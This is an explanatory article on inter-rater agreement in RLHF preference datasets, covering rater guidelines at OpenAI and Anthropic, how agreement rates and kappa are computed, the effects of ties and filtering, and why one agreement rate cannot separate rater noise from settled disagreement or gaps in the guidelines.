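# What low agreement between raters in preference datasets says about gaps in their guidelines

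## How raters produce preference data and what instructions they are given

Preference data are records of which of two responses from a language model a person judged to be better. Language models first learn to predict text from a large body of writing, and with only that training they often make up facts or ignore what the user asked for. Developers commonly correct this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they hire people to compare responses and then train the model to produce more of the kind those people choose. The people who compare responses are called raters, or in some papers labelers, annotators or crowdworkers. Each choice between two responses to the same prompt is a preference comparison, and the raters' guidelines are the written instructions on how to choose.

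Two raters who judge the same pairs of responses commonly disagree on a quarter to two fifths of them. The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which they choose the same response, and pure guessing would give 50 percent. When the rate is low, the developer has to work out why. Some raters may have hurried, while others may have judged carefully and reached opposite views on a point that the guidelines never addressed. The developer can catch hurried work by checking it more closely, but this won't fill a gap in the guidelines.

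### From one comparison to a trained model

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used examples like this one to teach raters for the AI company Anthropic what to look for. A user who has a cat and has just got a dog asks how to introduce them. One response advises bringing the animals together slowly, giving each a safe place to retreat to, and seeing a vet if serious problems arise. Another claims that 70 percent of owners with several pets have this trouble and promises that feeding the animals side by side always works. The rater should pick the first response, because the second contains an invented statistic and wrong advice. In the actual task, raters chatted with a model, chose between two possible responses at each turn, and continued the conversation from the one they picked. A typical conversation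 yielded about four comparisons.

The choice then becomes training data for a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built OpenAI's InstructGPT models this way. For each pair, their reward model learned by reducing the quantity

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

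Here x is the prompt, y₁ the response that the rater chose, y₂ the one that the rater rejected, and r the score. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference between two scores is the predicted log odds that a rater will prefer one response to the other. A difference of 0 means a predicted even split, and a difference of about 1.1 means that three choices in four are predicted to go to the higher-scoring response. The reward model would learn the same difference of 1.1 whether a quarter of raters firmly hold the minority view or every rater makes a mistake a quarter of the time, so the scores do not show why raters disagreed.

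In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this step, none with human judgments. The raters' choices therefore influence the model's responses to prompts well beyond the pairs they saw, as do their own answers to questions the guidelines left open.

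Ouyang and colleagues paid only one contractor to judge most comparisons, to limit costs. They also had each contractor rank four to nine responses at once and counted every pair in the ranking as a comparison. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so one person's reading of one prompt could decide 36 comparisons. At Anthropic, the person who wrote the message also chose between the responses. Measuring agreement therefore requires a second person to judge some of the same pairs. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found most of the major RLHF papers gave no agreement statistics in their methods sections.

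### Two sets of instructions

The InstructGPT and Anthropic datasets date from the same year and served much the same purpose, but the two teams took nearly opposite approaches to their raters.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's helpful-harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | About 30 regular workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork, plus a wider pool used mainly for red-teaming |
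| Selection | Screening test, partly on agreement with researchers | Spot-checks of the raters' own writing |
| Task | Rank four to nine responses | Pick the more helpful and honest of two responses or, in red-teaming, the more harmful |
| Order of priority | Helpfulness first for training data; truthfulness and harmlessness first for final evaluations | Separate tasks for helpfulness and harm |
| Near-ties | Raters could mark ties, which the researchers dropped | The researchers dropped choices of the weakest strength |

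OpenAI's screening test had four parts. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked responses by quality, and the researchers compared both sets of answers with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The test screened out some of the people who would have disagreed with the researchers. Even so, the raters it selected agreed with one another slightly less often than a comparison group hired without it (73 percent against 77).

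OpenAI changed the InstructGPT guidelines over the course of the project, most importantly the order of priorities. When raters were producing the training data, OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. The excerpt in the appendix of Ouyang et al. comes from the evaluation guidelines, so its priorities are the reverse of those used for the training data.

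That text instructs raters to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" and explains each word at some length. A helpful output follows the user's intention, answers the question the user meant to ask, and does not ramble. A truthful one contains accurate information and corrects a false premise instead of hedging. Harm covers physical, psychological and social injury to people, and damage to property, the environment and institutions. When these criteria conflict, the more truthful and harmless output should usually rank higher. The more helpful output ranks higher only if it is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a "high stakes domain" such as therapy, loan applications, or medical or legal advice. For borderline cases, the text instructs raters to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant,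 and in the end to "use your best judgment".

These guidelines are detailed but still leave a good deal to the rater. Raters must decide how much more helpful "much" is, and whether a question about a neighbour's overhanging tree is a request for legal advice. A rater who thinks it is will apply the general rule, while one who doesn't may apply the exception, and neither has misread the guidelines. All 19 raters who answered a survey agreed or strongly agreed that they knew from the instructions what they were supposed to do, yet raters on the same project differed on roughly a quarter of comparisons. Raters' confidence that they understand the instructions is therefore poor evidence that the guidelines determine which response to prefer.

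OpenAI initially had raters mark whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how someone might later use the output. The researchers replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class or contains violent content. They also gave raters guidance beyond the written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) also lists direct feedback on examples and informal conversations. The written instructions are therefore an incomplete record of the guidance these raters received.

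Bai and colleagues at Anthropic largely let raters "use their own intuitions" about what counts as helpful or harmful, because they wanted to test training techniques rather than prescribe what the two words mean. They also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would serve about as well as a smaller dataset that was checked more heavily. They selected raters by reading samples of their writing, because they guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges of its responses. They did not filter anyone by agreement. When they later compared raters' choices with their own on about 320 examples, agreement averaged only about 63 percent.

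Although Bai and colleagues relied on raters' "own intuitions", they also gave them some instructions. For the helpfulness task, they told raters to "use your overall judgment" and to ask whether a response was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help. They warned raters not to reward false claims, told them to be very suspicious of web links because the model had no internet access, and said that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. Partway through the project, they sent regular raters more suggestions, including to view factual inaccuracy as harmful, "or just view confident inaccuracy as harmful". Two raters could both follow that suggestion and still disagree about whether a response with a hesitant mistake is harmful.

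The other part of Anthropic's data came from red-teaming. Raters tried to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things and at each turn picked the more harmful of the two responses. The first batch had 42,000 of these comparisons and 44,000 for helpfulness. A rater who saw one insulting response and one with usable advice on robbing a bank had to decide for themselves which was more harmful. Bai and colleagues came to think that this design had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and recommended that others have raters choose the better response.

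They also had raters review each other's conversations, and found that agreement between author and reviewer was a poor guide to quality. As conversations grew more sophisticated, choosing between responses became harder, and authors who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Dismissing raters for low agreement would have removed some of those who asked the hardest questions.

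### Noise, settled disagreement and gaps in the guidelines

Two raters can disagree for several reasons. One is noise, which is variation in a rater's answers that does not reflect a settled view, such as a slip, inattention or an answer made up on the spot. For example, a shopper comparing two nearly identical white paints might call one warmer on Monday and the other warmer on Tuesday.

Settled disagreement is a difference between raters that would remain if each judged the same pair again with care. If one person takes milk in tea and another does not, asking them again next week will not change their answers. Some settled disagreements are value differences, meaning they concern what matters morally or socially rather than taste in length, format or style. For example, two sisters may disagree about whether to tell their frail father how serious his illness is, because one puts honesty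 first and the other wants to spare him distress.

Guideline underdetermination, by contrast, is a property of the guidelines rather than the raters. Guidelines are underdetermined when a rater who understands them correctly could still choose either response. Similarly, if a building bans loud music late at night, two neighbours who both understand the rule can disagree about whether half past ten is late. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem with how courts deal with vague statutes. According to the paper, a rule can be vague or conflict with another rule from the start, but a well-drafted rule can also turn out to be unclear when a new case arrives. "Minimize harm" might cover only physical harm, or it might include harm to feelings and reputation. Courts can narrow such questions through precedent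 and appeals, while raters usually have just a document and perhaps a chat room.

Anyone interpreting an agreement rate therefore has to ask separately whether raters who disagree would each make the same choice again and whether the guidelines settle the case.

Disagreement shows that the guidelines left a real question to the raters only if the raters would stand by their opposite choices and a correct reading of the guidelines permits both. Anthropic's guidelines warned raters about links, yet Bai and colleagues report that raters often preferred responses whose links did not work. A rater who did this every time would consistently disagree with a more careful colleague, but another rule about links would be of little use because the guidelines already covered the point. Conversely, if the guidelines are silent about a pair and the raters have no firm view of it, the guidelines have a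 gap but the disagreement is noise.

### AI raters

Many comparisons now come from language models. In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, a lecture for a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert says that human data was once the only source of reliable feedback, but that this changed quickly as models improved. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls AI feedback a major new trend and says it is much cheaper than human feedback. In one version, which Anthropic named constitutional AI, a model sees two responses and a principle from a written list, then picks the response that fits the principle better. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models and explained that Claude uses it to rank possible responses, and that these rankings can help train later versions. The announcement gives no figure for how much of the training relies on such rankings.

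Developers tend to write more specific principles for AI raters than human raters usually received, but AI raters can still interpret them differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behaviour, and asked whether each of 5,000 responses complied with it. Each pair of models agreed on 68 to 77 percent of responses. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance (0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.42. The models judged single responses rather than pairs, and the researchers deliberately wrote prompts that set one value against another, so agreement might well be higher on ordinary comparisons.

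Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the principles, not from oversight. In one case, a response gave a parent the homeschool science curriculum they had requested, which left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 passed the response because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet marked it as violating the factual accuracy requirement because it omitted two well-established theories. Resolving this disagreement would take a rule on whether an omission can count as an inaccuracy, not a more careful second look by both models.

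## The published agreement rates and what each one compares

Papers on preference data usually give a single agreement figure, most often between 60 and 80 percent. Its meaning depends on which people the researchers compared, how they counted ties, which judgments they left out, and how similar the responses in each pair were. Counting ties differently can change the figure by twenty points, even with the same raters, pairs and guidelines.

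One of the earliest figures comes from OpenAI. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired contractors to compare short summaries of Reddit posts and judged some of the same pairs themselves. The InstructGPT and Anthropic figures followed in 2022. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, collected crowdworkers' choices to build a simulator of human raters.

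Two later studies re-examined existing datasets. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had new raters judge 720 items from Anthropic's dataset. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two public datasets in which several people judged each pair. They reported weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

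| Source | People compared | Ties | Selection | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with researchers | Left out if either person was indifferent | Pairs from one model | 77 ± 2 percent |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | As above | As above | 73 ± 4 percent |
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | Training raters with each other | Raters could mark ties | Raters had passed a screening test | 72.6 ± 1.5 percent |
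| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | Held-out raters, who produced no training data, with each other | Raters could mark ties | No screening test | 77.3 ± 1.3 percent |
| Bai and colleagues (Anthropic) | Raters with researchers | Left out, with the weakest preferences | About 320 examples | About 63 percent |
| Dubois and colleagues | One rater with the majority of three | No tie option | Raters had agreed with the authors on over 70 percent of a test | 66 percent |
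| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Two new raters with each other | "No preference" was a third answer | All 720 items | 59 or 81 percent, depending on ties |
| Zhang and colleagues (MultiPref) | Crowdworkers and experts with each other | Raters could mark ties | Four judgments per pair | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues (HelpSteer2) | Three to five raters with each other | Equal scores count as a tie | High-disagreement items put back | Weighted kappa 0.389 |

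### Which people the figure compares

Anthropic's 63 percent measures how often raters agreed with researchers, so the raters could have agreed with each other much more or much less often. If two raters each agree with the researchers on 63 percent of pairs and their disagreements are independent, they will agree with each other on only about 53 percent (0.63² + 0.37²). If both disagree with the researchers on the same pairs, perhaps because both like long answers, they will agree with each other every time.

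The sample also had only 320 examples, so the margin of error is about five points either way. Bai and colleagues suspected it was a poor sample, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of the same type, about 70 percent consistency between human raters and domain experts. Such figures help a developer judge whether raters choose as the developer would want, but they are little help in judging whether two raters would choose alike.

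Dubois and colleagues compared one rater with the majority vote of three and found 66 percent agreement. That is probably higher than agreement between two individual raters would have been, because a majority vote is steadier than one person's judgment. In the summarization project, pooling three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent. Dubois and colleagues had also hired only 16 of 34 candidates, using the test in the table.

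The two papers also define their margins of error differently. Ouyang and colleagues report 95 percent confidence intervals, while Stiennon and colleagues report one standard error, which is about half as wide. The ± 4 for OpenAI's researchers would be about ± 8 as a 95 percent confidence interval, so the gap between 77 and 73 percent could easily be chance. The gap between InstructGPT's screened and unscreened raters is too large to be chance, if the stated margins are right.

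### Converting a percentage to kappa

Kappa, which puts guessing at 0 and perfect agreement at 1, comes from this formula:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the agreement rate and c is the rate expected by chance. When raters have two options and pick each about half the time, c is 0.5 and the formula reduces to κ = 2a − 1. InstructGPT's 72.6 percent gives a κ of 0.45, a little less than half the distance from chance to perfect agreement. Anthropic's 63 percent gives 0.26.

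In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. They agreed 71.4 percent of the time, with a published kappa of 0.428. The shortcut gives the same value, 2 × 0.714 − 1 = 0.428.

The shortcut fails when raters have a third option. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters chose the first response 43 percent of the time, the second 37 percent, and "no preference" 20 percent. Chance agreement is then about 36 percent, so an agreement rate of 59 percent corresponds to a kappa of about 0.36, rather than the 0.18 the shortcut would give.

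Weighted kappa needs even more care because it gives partial credit for near misses on a scale such as "slightly better" to "much better". In *Beyond Training* (2026), two people rated seven items on a four-point scale. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights, which penalise a disagreement by the square of its size. The HelpSteer2 and MultiPref figures use quadratic weights.

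Weighted kappa also counts how strongly each rater prefers a response, which the agreement rate ignores. If two raters narrowly prefer opposite responses, the agreement rate counts a full disagreement, but weighted kappa counts only a mild one. Raters who prefer the same response, one slightly and one strongly, agree fully by the agreement rate but only partly by weighted kappa. Using the shortcut to convert MultiPref's 0.268 back to an agreement rate gives 63 percent, which matches Anthropic's figure only by coincidence.

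Two papers have nearly equal agreement rates but very different chance-corrected scores. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts comparing research ideas agreed on overall quality 56.8 percent of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure) of about 0.60. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56.0 percent of the time, with an alpha of 0.118. The experts in *Ideation Arena* could call a tie, which counted as half a vote for each side. When one expert called a tie and another picked a winner, the mismatch probably lowered the agreement rate more than it lowered alpha.

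### Ties and weak preferences

Dsouza and Kovatchev counted the same judgments in more than one way, so their study isolates the effect of ties. They recruited 33 people through a graduate computer science course, trained them for an hour, and asked them to judge the "quality" of responses without defining the word. Two people judged each of the 720 items, half of which came from the helpful part of Anthropic's data and half from the harmless part.

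The two raters gave the same answer on 59 percent of items. If "no preference" counts as compatible with any answer, agreement rises to 81 percent. The published shares imply a rate of roughly 72 to 76 percent if one excludes items where either rater had no preference, as Stiennon and colleagues did. Unlike Anthropic's 63 percent, these are rates of agreement among raters. But the raters and instructions were new, so none of these rates is a corrected version of Anthropic's figure.

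The rule for ties can also change a comparison between groups of raters. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref, where each group supplied two judgments per pair. The two expert judgments differed on 50.1 percent of pairs, counting a tie as a separate answer, so Jha needed a rule for deciding what the experts as a group preferred when they split. Depending on the rule, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 2.5 to 29.8 percent of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where both groups were internally unanimous, which need no such rule, the figure was 9.2 percent.

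Raters also vary in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which covers judgments of aesthetic quality, individual raters' tie rates ranged from 0 to 25.7 percent of pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), about 26 percent of MultiPref judgments are ties. When one rater marks a tie and another a slight preference, they may see the pair the same way but use the scale differently.

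Some developers don't give raters the option of a tie. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) made raters choose one response unless neither was valid, to discourage neutral answers. But raters who see no difference still have to pick one, and on those pairs they will agree only about half the time.

Weak preferences can be almost as unreliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some comparisons after three days. When their first preference had been slight, they chose the same response again in only 17 of 29 cases. Bai and colleagues drew their 320 examples from data that excluded the weakest preferences, so agreement on everything the raters judged may have been below 63 percent.

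### Filtering before release

Published datasets often lack the judgments on which raters disagreed most. For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five people compared most pairs of responses on a six-point scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). Weighted kappa for the raw judgments was 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept the three closest judgments of each pair and discarded the 10 percent of pairs on which even those three differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.843. It reached 0.878 after they also removed the 22 percent of samples whose average rounded to zero.

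None of these steps changed the raters' judgments or the guidelines. Keeping only the three closest judgments automatically raises measured agreement. If five raters give −3, −2, −2, +1 and +3, the rule keeps the first three and drops the judgments of the two people who preferred the other response. If raters had only two options, at least three of any five votes would match, so even five people tossing coins would appear to agree perfectly.

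In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) followed a similar procedure for ratings of single responses. Weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 at first, 0.706 after improvements to the process and 0.791 after a final filter. By then the team and its contractor had excluded about half of all annotations. Some of the first increase may have come from clarifying how the guidelines applied to edge cases. But they had also removed raters who often disagreed with others and kept only the closest three ratings, so we cannot tell from these figures how much the clarification helped.

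This filtering helps explain why Zhang and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.389 on HelpSteer2. They restored the samples that the public release leaves out, and they measured agreement on the difference between the two responses' scores, whereas the original paper measured it on each score separately.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report the highest figure, a weighted kappa of 0.890 across more than 40,000 samples, many of them judged by specialists in science, programming or a particular language. They attribute this agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers and high-disagreement samples. A similar filter had raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843 on the earlier dataset, so 0.890 is weak evidence that specialists agree more than other raters do.

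### How similar the responses are

In the summarization project, agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65 to 85 percent. It was lowest for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same model, and highest for the most proficient raters comparing a model's summary with one by the post's author. Researchers agreed with each other on about 65 percent of the hardest pairs and 80 percent of the easiest (and about 95 percent of pairs they had discussed together), so the range reflects the difficulty of the pairs as well as raters' skill.

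Responses from one model are often hard to tell apart because they share the same strengths and faults. AlpacaFarm's training comparisons used pairs of responses from one model, and so did the comparisons behind the summarization project's main figures of 77 and 73 percent. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar effect across systems. Its expert raters agreed substantially more often on three systems of clearly different quality than on a set of six that included several similar ones.

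*ReFigBench* (2026) shows the same pattern with an automated judge that scored attempts to rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. The judge matched people's choices between two attempts about half the time when its scores were within two points of each other, and 87 percent of the time when they differed by more than ten points.

MultiPref is an exception. Jha sorted its pairs by the gap in overall quality between the two models and found that expert and crowd majorities differed on about half the pairs, whatever the size of the gap. This may be because a better model does not give a better response to every prompt, so many pairs of responses can be close in quality even when the gap between the models is large.

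### Whether the range has moved

Many recent studies use expert raters and longer tasks, but their agreement rates are similar to those of older studies. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI asked experts to compare pieces of work from their own occupations without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed 71 percent of the time. The experts who compared research reports averaged almost the same rate, 71.4 percent, but their agreement varied by subject, with a kappa of 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

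Other recent figures are both higher and lower. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed on nearly 80 percent of 300 pairs, each with responses from two different models. In *ReFigBench*, people agreed on 59.1 percent of the 154 pairs judged by more than one person, and the figures for research ideas and persuasive arguments were lower still. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 among three raters who judged 400 pairs of responses in dementia care, with three possible answers for each pair.

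The range of agreement rates shows no clear change since 2020, but expertise and time may still make a difference. Models have improved a great deal, so a recent pair may contain two good responses where an older one contained an obvious failure. Experts may agree more than crowdworkers would on the same pairs, but these rates come from different pairs, so they can't be used to test this.

### Why the rates cannot rank guidelines

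The difference between the summarization project's 77 percent agreement and Anthropic's 63 percent can't safely be attributed to guidelines. Stiennon and colleagues did give their raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, while Anthropic mostly relied on raters' intuitions. But agreement within the summarization project varied by about twenty points, more than the fourteen-point gap between the two projects. The tasks were also very different, since OpenAI's raters compared summaries of a few dozen words and Anthropic's compared replies in open-ended conversations, some of which they had steered towards harmful subjects.

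A developer who finds 65 percent agreement in new data may still have guidelines as good as InstructGPT's. The lower rate could come from comparing responses that are closer in quality, counting ties as disagreements, or keeping judgments that another team would have thrown away.

The developer can learn more by calculating the rate from the raw judgments, before any filter, once with ties counted as disagreements and once with ties left out. It also helps to separate slight preferences from strong ones, and pairs whose responses come from the same model from pairs whose responses come from different models. If raters mostly disagree through slight preferences between similar responses, a new rule may have little to settle. Cases where raters strongly prefer opposite responses are a better place to start looking for gaps in the guidelines.

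## What one agreement rate can and cannot show

Developers often use agreement to judge their guidelines. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, gives the usual interpretation that high agreement suggests clear guidelines, while low agreement can indicate vague instructions, too little training or a subjective task. A developer who has only the rate can't tell which explanation is right, because very different patterns of judgment can produce the same rate.

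### Three explanations of 72.6 percent

InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other on 72.6 percent of comparisons. The calculations below are illustrations, not published findings, except where a source is named. They leave out ties and assume that raters are assigned to pairs at random.

Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each rater finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate a is

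a = p² + (1 − p)²

If the agreement rate a is 0.726, each rater's chance of being right, p, would be about 0.84, so each would be wrong in about one of every six judgments. In 100 pairs, two raters would both be right on about 70, both be wrong on about 3, and disagree on the other 27. Every disagreement would come from one rater's mistake.

Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes. On 45 percent of pairs all raters prefer the same response, and on the other 55 percent they split evenly, each with a firm view. Two raters always agree on the unanimous pairs and agree half the time on the rest, so their agreement rate is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5, or about 0.73.

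A minority of raters who consistently disagree with the rest would also produce this rate. If five people in six prefer one response on every pair and the sixth firmly prefers the other, two raters chosen at random agree with probability (5/6)² + (1/6)², or about 0.72. The formula is the same as for independent mistakes, except that 1/6 is the share of people who dissent rather than the chance of an error.

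The right response depends on which explanation is true. If the disagreement is all mistakes, the developer can pool several raters' votes and most of the mistakes will cancel out. If people divide evenly, the pooled result depends on chance. If there is a steady minority, a majority vote removes the views of a sixth of the raters and leaves data that show no sign of disagreement.

### What the rate does establish

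If each pair has a right answer, a single agreement rate still sets a minimum for how often raters err. When two raters disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so disagreement on 27.4 percent of pairs means that raters err on at least 13.7 percent of judgments on average, whether or not their mistakes are independent. The true error rate could be much higher, because raters who make the same mistake agree with each other.

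The rate also limits how well a reward model can predict one rater's choice. A model that always predicts the more popular response would match individual raters about 84 percent of the time if they make independent mistakes or if there is a steady minority, but only about 73 percent of the time if pairs are either unanimous or evenly split. Every other pattern that produces 72.6 percent agreement gives a figure between these two. So a reward model that matches individual raters on 73 percent of pairs could already be as accurate as possible, or it could still have a lot to learn about them.

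### Adding more raters per pair

OpenAI's summarization data allow a rough test of these explanations, because several raters judged some of the same pairs. Stiennon and colleagues report that raters agreed with each other 72 percent of the time. Individual raters agreed with researchers equally often, and the majority vote of three raters agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time.

Since raters agreed with researchers about as often as with each other, it is reasonable to treat a researcher as one more rater. If all disagreement comes from independent mistakes, an agreement rate of 72 percent means that each person is right about 83 percent of the time. The majority of three is right when at least two of them are, which has probability

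p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.92

The majority and the researcher agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens about 78 percent of the time (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17).

If raters are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair, taking the majority of three does not raise agreement with the researcher. A single rater already matches the researcher on every unanimous pair, and on evenly split pairs a single rater and a majority of three each match half the time. If instead the same minority share of raters dissents on every pair, but the dissenters change from pair to pair, the majority of three matches the researcher on 78 percent of pairs, by the same calculation as for mistakes.

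| Explanation | What happens on each pair | One rater with a researcher | Majority of three with a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | Each person is right 83 percent of the time | 72 percent | 78 percent |
| Unanimous or evenly split | Everyone agrees on 44 percent of pairs and people divide evenly on the rest | 72 percent | 72 percent |
| Steady minority | About one person in six firmly dissents | 72 percent | 78 percent |
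| OpenAI's data | | 72 percent | 77 percent |

The observed gain is evidence against the idea that all pairs are either unanimous or evenly split. Most of the pairs that raters disagreed about probably had a more popular response. However, Stiennon and colleagues give no margin of error for the 77 percent, and their other agreement figures have standard errors of two to four points. A mixture of patterns would also fit. If a fifth of the pairs followed the unanimous-or-even pattern and the rest followed either of the other patterns, the predicted agreement would be 77 percent, and about one pair in nine would still divide people evenly.

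One agreement rate can't distinguish mistakes from a consistent minority preference, and adding raters would not change that. If a thousand people each judged a pair once, the developer would know quite precisely that 83 percent chose the first response. But the other 17 percent could have chosen the second by mistake or because they preferred it, and the count would be the same.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried leaving out the raters with the poorest agreement, which did not help the reward model. This doesn't settle the matter either. Those raters may have held real views, so that removing them removed useful information, or they may only have made more mistakes than others while still giving enough correct answers to help the model more than their errors hurt it.

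### A proof that the choices are not enough

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that this limit is general. They count a choice of the first response as +1, a choice of the second as −1, and no preference as 0. They then define three quantities for each pair of responses:

- μ is the average answer, which shows how far people lean towards one response.
- τ is persistent disagreement. Each rater has an average answer that they would give over many repeats, and τ is the variance of these averages across raters.
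- α is the share of answers that express no preference, for example because the rater sees a tie.

Many rating tasks force a choice, so Saravanan and colleagues assume that a rater with no preference picks a response by tossing a fair coin. They show that if each choice is anonymous and each rater judges the pair once, the data reveal μ and nothing more. Persistent disagreement and hidden ties can take any values that satisfy

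α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

When choices split evenly, μ is 0. The raters might all be wavering (τ = 0, α = 0), they might form two equal groups with firm, opposite preferences (τ = 1, α = 0), or none of them might have any preference (τ = 0, α = 1). When choices split 84 to 16, μ is 0.68 and α can be as high as 0.32, so nearly a third of raters could be choosing at random while everyone else prefers the same response. If every pair looked like this, two raters would agree about 73 percent of the time. Random choice by raters with no preference is therefore a fourth explanation for such a rate in datasets that offer no tie option.

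The proof implies that choices alone cannot reliably distinguish two situations that produce the same pattern of choices but call for different actions, such as correcting mistakes in one and preserving a minority view in the other. Any test that uses only those choices will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations, however many choices the developer collects. The proof also assumes that raters with no preference choose as if by flipping a fair coin. If they tended to pick whichever response came first, the choices would reveal even less.

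Saravanan and colleagues show that asking the same raters again reveals τ and that offering a "no preference" option reveals α. They simulated three kinds of pairs with matching vote shares that needed different treatment. A rule that used only anonymous choices did little better than chance at picking the right treatment. Adding repeat ratings let the rule recognise persistent disagreement but not hidden ties, while adding a "no preference" option did the reverse. The rule identified all three kinds reliably only when it had both repeat ratings and the "no preference" option.

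Even a correct value of τ would not show that the guidelines have a gap. Saravanan and colleagues point out that persistent disagreement may come from raters holding different values or from raters consistently reading the task in different ways. One of those readings could be wrong.

### Models that estimate raters' errors

Some statistical methods estimate how often each rater is wrong, even when the right answers are unavailable. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, trace many of these methods to work by Dawid and Skene in 1979. The methods search for the combination of true answers and individual error rates that makes the recorded judgments most probable. A rater who often disagrees with the answers that others support gets a high estimated error rate.

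As Xu and Jurgens explain, these models assume that each item has one hidden true answer, so they attribute disagreement to unreliable raters. If a minority of raters consistently disagreed with the rest, such a model would estimate that the minority makes many mistakes. This estimate would follow from the assumption of one true answer, and the data could not contradict it.

The models also need other assumptions. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) cites earlier work that requires at least three informative labels per item to determine the error rates. Its own result requires the labels on an item to be independent, and they aren't when raters share a view or a misunderstanding.

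*NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) presents a model that uses information about raters' backgrounds to remove noisy judgments while keeping systematic disagreement. On synthetic data in which groups really disagreed, the model recovered the true answers better than traditional methods did. But it can keep only disagreement that follows the backgrounds the developer recorded. If raters disagree over whether they like long answers, for reasons unrelated to age or nationality, a model given only their age and nationality may treat the minority's judgments as noise.

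### Low agreement without a gap in the guidelines

OpenAI's summarization instructions show how both noise and settled disagreement can arise with or without a gap in the guidelines. The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Qualities listed earlier generally counted for more, but raters had no "hard and fast rules" for trading one off against another.

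Stiennon and colleagues give the example of a Reddit post by a young man who wants tips for a first date at the beach, but the summaries and raters in this table are invented.

| | Guidelines settle the pair | Guidelines leave the pair open |
|---|---|---|
| **Noise** | Two summaries are alike, except that one wrongly says the couple will go swimming. A tired rater misses the error and picks that summary. | Two accurate summaries differ by one synonym. A rater picks one today and would pick the other tomorrow. |
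| **Settled disagreement** | One summary repeats the man's question and the other answers it. A rater always picks the answer, although the task is to summarise the post. | One summary covers slightly more of the post and the other is much easier to read. One rater always favours coverage and another always favours readability. |

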